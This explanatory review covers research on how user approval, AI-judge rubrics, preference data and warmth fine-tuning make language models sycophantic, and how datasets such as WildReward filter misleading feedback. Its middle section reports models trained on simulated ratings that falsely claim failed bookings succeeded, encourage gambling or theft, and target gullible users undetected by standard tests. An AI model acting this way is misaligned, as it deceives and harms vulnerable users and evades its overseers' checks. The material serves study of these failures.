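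The researchers also think their analysis supports using feedback that doesn't come from human raters, such as explicit rules or oversight by other models. This would avoid copying the raters' bias, but the rules can introduce their own.

### Tilted instructions for AI judges

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether grading a model on an attractive quality such as empathy could teach it to agree too much. They trained a model on scores from an AI judge and varied only the judge's grading instructions, or rubric.

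The researchers deliberately looked for values likely to have this effect. They had a Claude model rate about 3,600 labels, from an existing catalogue of values that AI models express in conversation, on how likely each was to encourage sycophancy. For each of the 200 highest-rated values, the model then predicted which of two answers a judge who prized that value would prefer in 20 test cases. The researchers chose 20 distinct values, including supportiveness, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony, from those for which the model most often predicted that the judge would prefer the sycophantic answer.

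Another Claude model wrote the rubrics. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of its rubrics came close to requiring it. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that emphasised the opposite, usually accuracy or frank criticism.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, separately with each of the 40 rubrics and with a neutral one. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and the judge scored each from 1 to 5. GRPO then computes how far each answer stands above or below its group:

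advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. If four answers score 4 and four score 3, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 5 and 1. A judge who only slightly prefers the agreeable answers can change the model as much as one who strongly prefers them, provided the scores don't differ for any other reason.

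The researchers measured the effect by giving each trained model about 3,300 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. For each value, the table shows how much more often the models trained to emphasise it agreed inappropriately than those trained on its opposite, and how far the two groups differed on the 0-to-6 agreeability scale.

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) | Gap in agreeability score |
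|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| 250 | +1.07 | +0.05 |
| 500 | +1.66 | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | +2.95 | +0.17 |

After step 10, the gap in inappropriate agreement grew by roughly a quarter of a point per 100 steps and showed no sign of levelling off. By step 250, the emphasised version was more sycophantic for all 20 values, and it still was at step 1,000. This consistency is the best evidence in the experiment, since most of the individual models were hard to distinguish from the neutral one. The largest final gap was 5.98 points, for supportiveness.

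The effect is modest. At step 1,000, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for the emphasised rubrics, 37.9% for the neutral one and 36.9% for the opposites. About a third of the gap between the emphasised and opposite rubrics comes from the opposites reducing sycophancy. These differences are much smaller than the jumps in the flattery example, but the two are not directly comparable, because the example describes where training would eventually end up under a KL penalty. This experiment stopped after 1,000 small steps, and its published settings list no such penalty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that larger models, other algorithms or KL regularisation might weaken the effect.

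They also repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, and this time the gaps went in both directions. Emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, and its rubric rewarded answers that mirrored the user's framing. Emphasising realistic expectations reduced inappropriate agreement, and its rubric penalised answers that left clearly unrealistic assumptions uncorrected.

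## What models learn from approval-driven data

In the rubric experiment, a thousand training steps produced a gap of about three percentage points in inappropriate agreement. Training on simulated thumbs ratings has produced much larger changes, some of them dangerous. When judging such results, it helps to distinguish changes in a model's style from changes in its conduct, such as starting to tell users that failed bookings went through. A single change in conduct is not enough to show that the model's values have changed.

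### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had another model write about 128,000 opening situations for conversations, in four groups they call environments.

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants support for it | Encourage the behaviour |
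| Booking assistance | The user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

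A language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. In most runs, each round sampled 160 situations per environment, so each label went to about ten conversations per environment. The researchers trained the answering model with KTO, generated new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

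At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful or deceptive answers could win the user's approval. Harmful conduct appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This result was not guaranteed, because KTO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and the original model wrote almost nothing harmful except in action advice. Small differences between acceptable answers were apparently enough to start the shift toward harmful ones. In one conversation after training, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The model praised her plan and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

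The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler training method that used only the best-rated conversations produced similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

Not all real users are gameable, and many people with a drinking problem would welcome honest advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

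The formula for the optimal policy explains why a small minority of gameable users can be enough. It gives the best distribution of answers for each prompt separately, so a prompt's rarity affects how quickly training finds those answers but not what they are. The prompt only has to distinguish gameable users from the rest. In this experiment, it included notes about the user, labelled as the assistant's memory, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

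The hint did not have to be so explicit. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the notes on the two groups differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to behave harmfully with people who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible people. In another version, both groups had identical opening situations, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest. A user's tone could presumably also serve as a cue, if people who write in that tone are easier to please with bad answers.

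### Attempts to prevent or detect the harm

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a test of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

Misbehaviour is hard to detect in an average score when a model directs it at only a few users. If a model misbehaves with every gameable user and nobody else, and those users are 2% of the population, a test on randomly chosen users will show misbehaviour in only 2% of conversations. A test made of general questions may not contain any cue that triggers the behaviour.

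The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data to every round of training. They took two public sets of comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split the pairs into desirable and undesirable answers for KTO. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, this material did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk. But it improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them could have concluded that the model was becoming safer.

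Their other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful answers.
- The judge received a list of principles to apply.
- The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- The researchers kept the rejected conversations and used them as negative examples.

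Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of it worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the filtered model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to recognise this as harmful, and users would find it harder to detect than a booking that didn't exist.

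The judge was better at spotting harm in therapy talk and political questions, and it removed much of the harmful material from the training data. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Gameable users will tend to give the highest ratings to the most indulgent conversations that pass a filter, so training can keep pushing the model towards the limit of what the judge accepts.

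These results clearly show a change in behaviour, but it is less clear whether they show a change in values. The harmful behaviour spread to other kinds of problems within the same environment and often to other environments, as one would expect if the model had acquired a general priority. But the model trained with 2% gameable users still gave most people sound advice about gambling and theft, so it had not come to endorse either in general. It gave both the gameable users and the majority answers that suited what each group would approve of. Someone who saw its answers to both groups could reasonably infer that it prioritised approval, but its answers to the majority alone would not support that inference.

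Williams and colleagues also gave a therapy model a private space to reason before answering. The model had been trained with 10% gameable users, and its training had not included any such reasoning. The reasoning it wrote almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, so it is weak evidence about the model's aims.

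### The objection that the users were simulated

No real person took part in the feedback experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool consistently fails, and in the action-advice scenario, users who choose the harmful action have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.

The researchers mainly reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. Because 2% was enough, a reader only has to accept that a small minority of real users would sometimes reward answers like these. The researchers add that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be very costly and could be unethical. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding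 questions. They argue that users should be easier to game than paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer.

The reply makes the risk credible, but even if some users are gameable, a model will not necessarily learn to exploit them. The simulated users rated every answer on a fine scale. If real users rated one message in a thousand, like those who left hearts for Meta's chatbot, and 2% of them were gameable, a million messages would yield only about 20 ratings from gameable users. A service with hundreds of millions of users could still collect plenty, but the signal would be much noisier than in the simulation. In the basic experiment, the simulated ratings were the only reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined user feedback with other rewards.

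When Meta later trained a model on real users' heart reactions, the model mostly changed in style, with a small rise in safety violations. This milder result does not rule out the pattern that Williams and colleagues found, because an average over all users could hide harm to a few.

Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, and suggest that this training could have contributed. A handful of cases cannot establish that, especially since lonely or distressed people may be more likely to use such services.

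### Where sycophancy appears during training

Approval can teach a model to manipulate people without being the main reason released models are sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, after preference training, and at the end of training.

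They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often the model chooses the opinion that matches the user's self-description, so a neutral model would score 50%. ELEPHANT measures how often the model validates the user, answers indirectly or accepts the user's framing, mostly in personal advice. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

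| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
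| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after SFT as they were at the end of training. The largest increase after SFT was in OLMo's score on the Perez test, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Rewarding checkable answers evidently does not prevent sycophancy on other kinds of question.

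These figures are good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence about user feedback. None of the three models had a reward based on users' clicks, so the study does not test an update like OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the SFT data came from more advanced models, which had been through preference training. The open models could therefore have learned raters' preference for agreement indirectly, from example answers written by the more advanced models. As a first check, the researchers scored a public set of human preferences and found it less sycophantic than the open models' own SFT and preference data. This result is some evidence against indirect learning, but one dataset is not enough to settle the question.

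Their scores came from a way of looking for sycophancy inside a model that is closely related to persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. As Lambert explains, the persona vector method rests on the assumption that a personality trait corresponds to a direction in the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Researchers collect these numbers for text that shows the trait and for text that doesn't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. They can do this automatically from a description of the trait. Adding the resulting vector while the model writes should strengthen the trait, subtracting it should weaken the trait, and tracking it can reveal when the model's character is shifting.

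Researchers can use the same direction to examine data before training a model on it. Training makes the example answers more likely, so if they lie further in the sycophancy direction than the model's own answers would, training on them should make the model more sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues built their vector from 450 questions in which a user stated an opinion and the model had to answer A or B. Within each pair, only the final letter differed, with one letter agreeing with the user and the other disagreeing. They then scored each training example x:

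s(x) = (average activation over x − average over all the training data) · v

Here v is the sycophancy direction, scaled to length one, and the activations are the values in the residual stream. A positive score means the example lies further along the sycophancy direction than the average training example.

The researchers first checked that the vector affected behaviour. On 20 open-ended prompts, adding it raised an AI judge's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu. For OLMo, the score rose only from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting the vector lowered it to 16.2. The data scores for OLMo are therefore less trustworthy.

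On average, SFT data scored higher than preference data for Tülu, lower for OLMo, and about the same for SmolLM3. Because the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposed them to more sycophancy overall. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were SFT datasets.

The comparison of volumes is less convincing than it looks, because preference training learns from the difference between two answers. A pair in which both answers score 0.10 on the sycophancy direction does not train the model towards sycophancy, but a pair in which the chosen answer scores 0.01 and the rejected one −0.03 does, even though both scores are low. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the data did favour the sycophancy direction, although the resulting change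 in behaviour was small and inconsistent.

The vector may respond partly to cheerfulness, even though the researchers built it from agreement. The highest-scoring examples tended to include words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The researchers describe the scores as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

### Tracing stances through training

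Sycophancy is only one aspect of what a model learns to prefer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied models' positions on contested subjects. They wrote a model's value on a topic T as three averages:

v(T) = (average P(support), average P(neutral), average P(oppose))

Each average covers many questions on one topic, with five answers per question. The researchers used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They collected answers at each point in training, and GPT-4o classified each one. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with 92% of the classifications. The definition covers political and moral stances, but not whether a model puts accuracy ahead of approval.

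As in the study by Yang and colleagues, SFT had a large effect. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and nearly peaked after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The training data differed in a similar way, with about 72% of the relevant examples neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

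They then trained the models further on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two common preference datasets. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
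| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The paper describes these changes as minimal, but the largest ones seem too big for that description. Support on climate change rose more under PPO and SimPO than support on immigration had risen during fine-tuning on Alpaca. The small figures for DPO also obscure a 10-point rise in opposition on both immigration and climate change, as neutral answers became less common. Many of the shifts were small, but the table does not support the general claim that ordinary preference data leaves a model's stances unchanged.

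Bhatia and colleagues give a plausible reason why the shifts were not larger. In these datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took much the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. To test this, they wrote artificial pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always chosen, and in the other it was always rejected.

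DPO raised the three-billion-parameter Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points when supportive answers were chosen. SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO did not change it. When opposing answers were chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances considerably if the labels consistently favour one side, although the result depends on the algorithm and on where the model starts. PPO caused more drift with a smaller β. The researchers report the reverse for DPO, which contradicts the formula for the optimal policy, so those runs may have stopped well short of the optimum.

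Users who like agreement each reward their own view, so their labels would not consistently favour one side. Training on these labels could teach a model to mirror the views of whoever is asking, without changing its average answer to a neutral question. The measure used in *Value Drifts* might then show no change, even though the model had learned to prioritise agreeing with the user over keeping its previous position.

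### Training a model to sound warm

If preference pairs differ mainly in tone and style, much of what a model learns directly from them will be tone and style. That would be fairly harmless if a model could become friendlier without becoming less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o.

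The researchers took 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to be warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers trained the models on the rewritten answers with ordinary SFT, without any ratings. The trained models sounded warmer, both to human raters and on an automatic measure. The measure compared how likely a text was after a phrase such as "My friend said" with how likely it was after "The stranger said".

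The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

The researchers also added sentences expressing a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a false belief to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between them may not mean much.

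| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect on the gap of any single feeling or attitude. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference. The gap was smallest when users admired the model or deferred to it. But the gap is a difference between two models, so a smaller one could also mean that the original models did worse.

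Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to find out whether warmth itself was responsible:

- **Cold answers.** They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning as such was not the cause.
- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
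- **Refusals.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** The warm models' answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. After adjusting for this, warmth training still raised the error rate by 7.0 points.
- **Instructions instead of training.** Telling three of the original models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

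The comparison with cold answers is the most informative of these checks, but the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than tone. The researchers wanted warm answers to include empathy, informal language and "validating language", and validation is close to agreement. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making them friendlier, the models could have learned to soften corrections too. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, but they might have missed a slight softening.

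Taken at face value, the experiment shows that changing the models' style changed their behavior. Their refusals stayed the same, which is evidence against a general change in values. The extra errors on plain trivia questions are also hard to explain as a desire to please, because the user had not said what answer they hoped for. The warm models gave up correct answers more often when the user believed something else, and these additional errors come closer to a change in priorities.

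This suggests that a model trained on user feedback could become less accurate as a side effect of becoming warmer, even if users reward warm answers and every rewarded answer is true. Developers could not remove this danger by carefully checking individual labels. Ibrahim and colleagues used rewritten answers rather than approval, so their experiment does not demonstrate that approval has this effect, but the hearts experiment at Meta shows that approval can make a model more cheerful.

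Neither *Value Drifts* nor the warmth study isolates the effect of the user's tone in preference data. Bhatia and colleagues varied the stance of the answers, while Ibrahim and colleagues varied the tone of the answers during training but varied the user's tone only during testing. A direct experiment would rewrite the user's messages in one dataset to be neutral, flattering or hostile, keep the answer pairs and labels the same, and train a separate model on each version. Testing all three models on the same neutral and emotional prompts would show whether the user's tone had affected what they learned. A second experiment could keep the messages and answers fixed and have raters in different moods label them, to measure the other main way tone enters the data.

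### User profiles without any training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how much a model's behavior changes when the prompt includes information about the user. They tested 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, with the same kind of messages as in the rubric experiment. Each message was written for a particular fictional user, and the researchers varied the text before it. The table shows how much the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with having no text before the message.

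| Text before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |

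The profile had a positive effect on every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A technical conversation of about 32,000 tokens reduced the profile's effect from 6.97 to 3.87 points (the difference between +2.42 and −1.45). Personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from a different fictional user, so recognising the person cannot explain the whole effect.

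The average effect of a profile is more than twice the gap the same researchers produced by training on contrasting rubrics for a thousand steps. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the training experiment used one small model and the profile experiment used 14, most of them much larger. Still, anyone who finds that an assistant has become more agreeable should check what its memory feature adds to the prompt before blaming the training data. Removing the profile removes its effect but does not change what the model learned in training.

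This change in behavior depends on context. It does not show that the model's values have changed, although it may reveal that the model already gave some priority to agreeing with people it knew about. Training can build on that tendency. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model could identify from notes about the user whom it could please with harmful advice.

How defensive the user seemed mattered more than the profile did. Without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. However, the two groups of messages made different claims, so tone may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also tried to vary how the messages applied pressure, using tactics such as flattery, hostility and persistence. Two AI judges checked a sample and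 agreed that the intended tactic was dominant in only 23.3% of cases, so the study cannot reliably compare the influence of flattery with that of hostility.

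## Removing misleading reactions and unreliable raters from a dataset

Dataset builders can remove some misleading reactions before training. They select conversations, classify users' reactions, drop the unclear ones, check the rest, and decide how much each user should count. *WildReward* describes most of these steps in detail. For the paper, researchers at Tsinghua University turned WildChat conversations into labelled answers and used them to train a reward model, also called WildReward.

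### Selecting conversations

The researchers kept only English and Chinese conversations. They wrote rules to remove requests that needed images, web search or a document the model couldn't see, along with questions about the model's identity. They also removed examples with more than 20 turns of earlier conversation, requests of fewer than five words and answers of fewer than ten words.

None of these rules is about tone, but the minimum length for answers could still affect the tone of those that remain. "No, water boils at a lower temperature up there" correctly answers the pasta question but would be removed because it is only nine words long, while the warm, false reply would probably be kept.

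Jin and colleagues, who also worked with WildChat, kept only users with at least three conversations, because they needed enough material to infer each person's preferences. They dropped users with more than 100 because those accounts often sent low-quality instructions generated by a program. They also excluded conversations of more than ten turns and used a language model to identify users who gave meaningful feedback. These choices favour regular users who explain what they want. Excluding people who visit only once removes some empty thanks, but it also removes people who got a good answer the first time.

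### Classifying reactions and dropping the unclear ones

*WildReward* first used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages. The model marked 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a manual check of 200 of these messages, about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the rest were relevant follow-up questions.

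To build the dataset itself, they had the same model sort reactions into five levels of satisfaction.

| Level | Example | Score used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You forgot to mention the limitations." | 2 |
| Neutral or ambiguous | "Okay, next question." | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" | 3 |
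| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The researchers instructed the classifier to label a message neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level, and warned that dissatisfied users often ask follow-up questions too. Dropping the neutral messages left about 186,000 labelled answers and avoided a problem in Meta's work on hearts, where every message without a heart counted as a negative example.

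The instructions let tone influence the labels, and it affects positive labels more than negative ones. A follow-up question counts as positive engagement only if it has "positive emotional framing", such as excitement or approval. If two users ask the same question about the same answer and only one begins with "Great point!", that user's message becomes a positive label and the other's is normally dropped. Complaints don't need any emotion to count, because "this code doesn't run" is a correction in any tone.

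As an exception to the neutral default, the classifier may assess the answer itself when a user's message is unclear, marking a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejected. These labels record the classifier's assessment rather than the user's, so they are less exposed to the user's mood but more exposed to the biases of AI judges, some of which favour agreeable answers. *WildReward* doesn't report how many labels were produced this way.

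The researchers relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it in the same conversation. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of the two messages' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) and required a value above 0.6. This added about 12,310 positive examples, enlarging the positive group by 29%. The researchers checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported the idea, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Relabelling also spreads approval to neighbouring answers, so a single compliment from an effusive user can produce several positive labels.

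These figures imply that the finished dataset has about 55,000 positive labels, or 29% of the total. In the first sample, only about 6% of the non-neutral messages were positive. Much of the difference must come from the broader definition of positive feedback, and the labels it added have the least direct connection with answer quality.

To train the reward model, the researchers used ordinal regression, which respects the order of the scores without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The model estimates the probability that the user's score k exceeds each threshold, and the reward is the expected score:

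R = 1 + P(k > 1) + P(k > 2) + P(k > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. As with thumbs ratings, a user's general good mood can raise the score.

### Complaints about justified refusals

*WildReward* used gpt-oss-120b to review the negative labels, so that complaints about justified refusals would not teach the reward model that refusing was wrong. For each one, gpt-oss-120b checked whether the response was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. *WildReward* corrected the label if the refused request was harmful and kept it if the request was harmless.

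This check corrected only about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. To measure its effect, the researchers trained versions of the four-billion-parameter reward model with and without the check, then tested them on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to choose the better of two answers. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench's two safety subsets and their average.

| Training data | Harmful request: refusal should win | Harmless request: helpful answer should win | Average |
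|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 90.4% | 72.0% | 81.2% |
| Without the extra positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% | 72.9% |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% | 67.6% |

Without the check, the reward model scored the wrong answer higher for most harmful requests. These few labels probably have such a large effect because refusals are rare in ordinary conversations and complaints about them all push in the same direction. The resulting bias is confined to a small part of the data, so the other 185,000 labels do little to counteract it. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the paper gives only one figure for each version and leaving out both steps reduced accuracy on refusals less than leaving out the check alone, which is hard to explain.

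The check also has a drawback that *WildReward* doesn't discuss. With it, the reward model wrongly rejected the helpful answer to 28% of harmless requests, compared with 3% without it. If 10% of the requests that a model might refuse were harmful, the reward model trained with the check would make the wrong choice 26% of the time, and the one trained without it 10% of the time. The two would make equally many mistakes if 29% of the requests were harmful. A developer may still want the check, because helping with a harmful request can be much worse than refusing a harmless one. How much weight to give each kind of mistake is a value judgement that can't be made from error counts alone.

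The higher average is some evidence that the corrected labels helped the reward model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. However, a model that nearly always favours compliance can also improve its average simply by favouring refusals more often.

The check covers only complaints about refusals, so it would miss other misleading reactions, such as praise for complying with a harmful request. And if the assistant had told the pasta user the truth and she had replied "No, that's wrong", her message would still count as a rejection of a correct answer.

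### Whether real reactions resist superficial style

RM-Bench also tests whether length and formatting distort reward models' scores. The correct answer is more elaborate in style than the wrong one in the Easy pairs, similar in the Normal pairs, and less elaborate in the Hard pairs. The table compares the larger WildReward model with three reward models trained on preference pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
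|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| InternLM2-reward, 20B | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |

WildReward did best on the Hard pairs of the reward models compared, and its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points between Easy and Hard, compared with 44 for the Nemotron model. The researchers suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers, whereas a model trained on comparisons can learn to favour whichever answer looks more thorough. This is plausible because about 70% of their labels are complaints. By contrast, Meta's P[Love] model, which was trained only to predict hearts, rewarded cheerfulness.

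The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label source, though. The reward models also differ in underlying language model, training method and amount of training data, and some preference datasets contain labels from AI judges instead of paid raters. InternLM2's accuracy fell by only 17 points, so training on preference pairs doesn't always produce a strong bias towards style. WildReward's labels came from a classifier that sometimes assessed the answers directly, which may account for part of its advantage. WildReward also didn't keep its lead on RewardBench, where it scored 86.0% and INF-ORM scored 95.1%.

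The researchers didn't test warmth or agreement, which are different from length and formatting. They used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to rank. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. The largest gains were on two tests graded by an AI judge. None of the six tests measures sycophancy, so the trained model could have become more agreeable without affecting these results.

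### Checking reactions with another model

Some reactions are justified but apply only to one person. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. That is useful for personalising the assistant, but a general model shouldn't learn from it that every pasta recipe must be vegan. The researchers used a Gemini model to filter real complaints, keeping only the 47.9% it classified as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer checked 165 of the classifications and agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7%, and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest.

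A model can therefore screen out many personal wishes, but it is less reliable at deciding whether a complaint led to a better answer. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model create 2,000 faulty versions by introducing four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. Two other models then revised each faulty answer, once with a simulated complaint about the error and once without. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real complaints. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

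| Data and revising model | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Artificial errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two was better. For artificial errors, it chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 80.9% of the time when Qwen had. For real complaints, the figures were only 34% and 54%. (It could also declare a tie, so the other cases were not all choices of the worse answer.)

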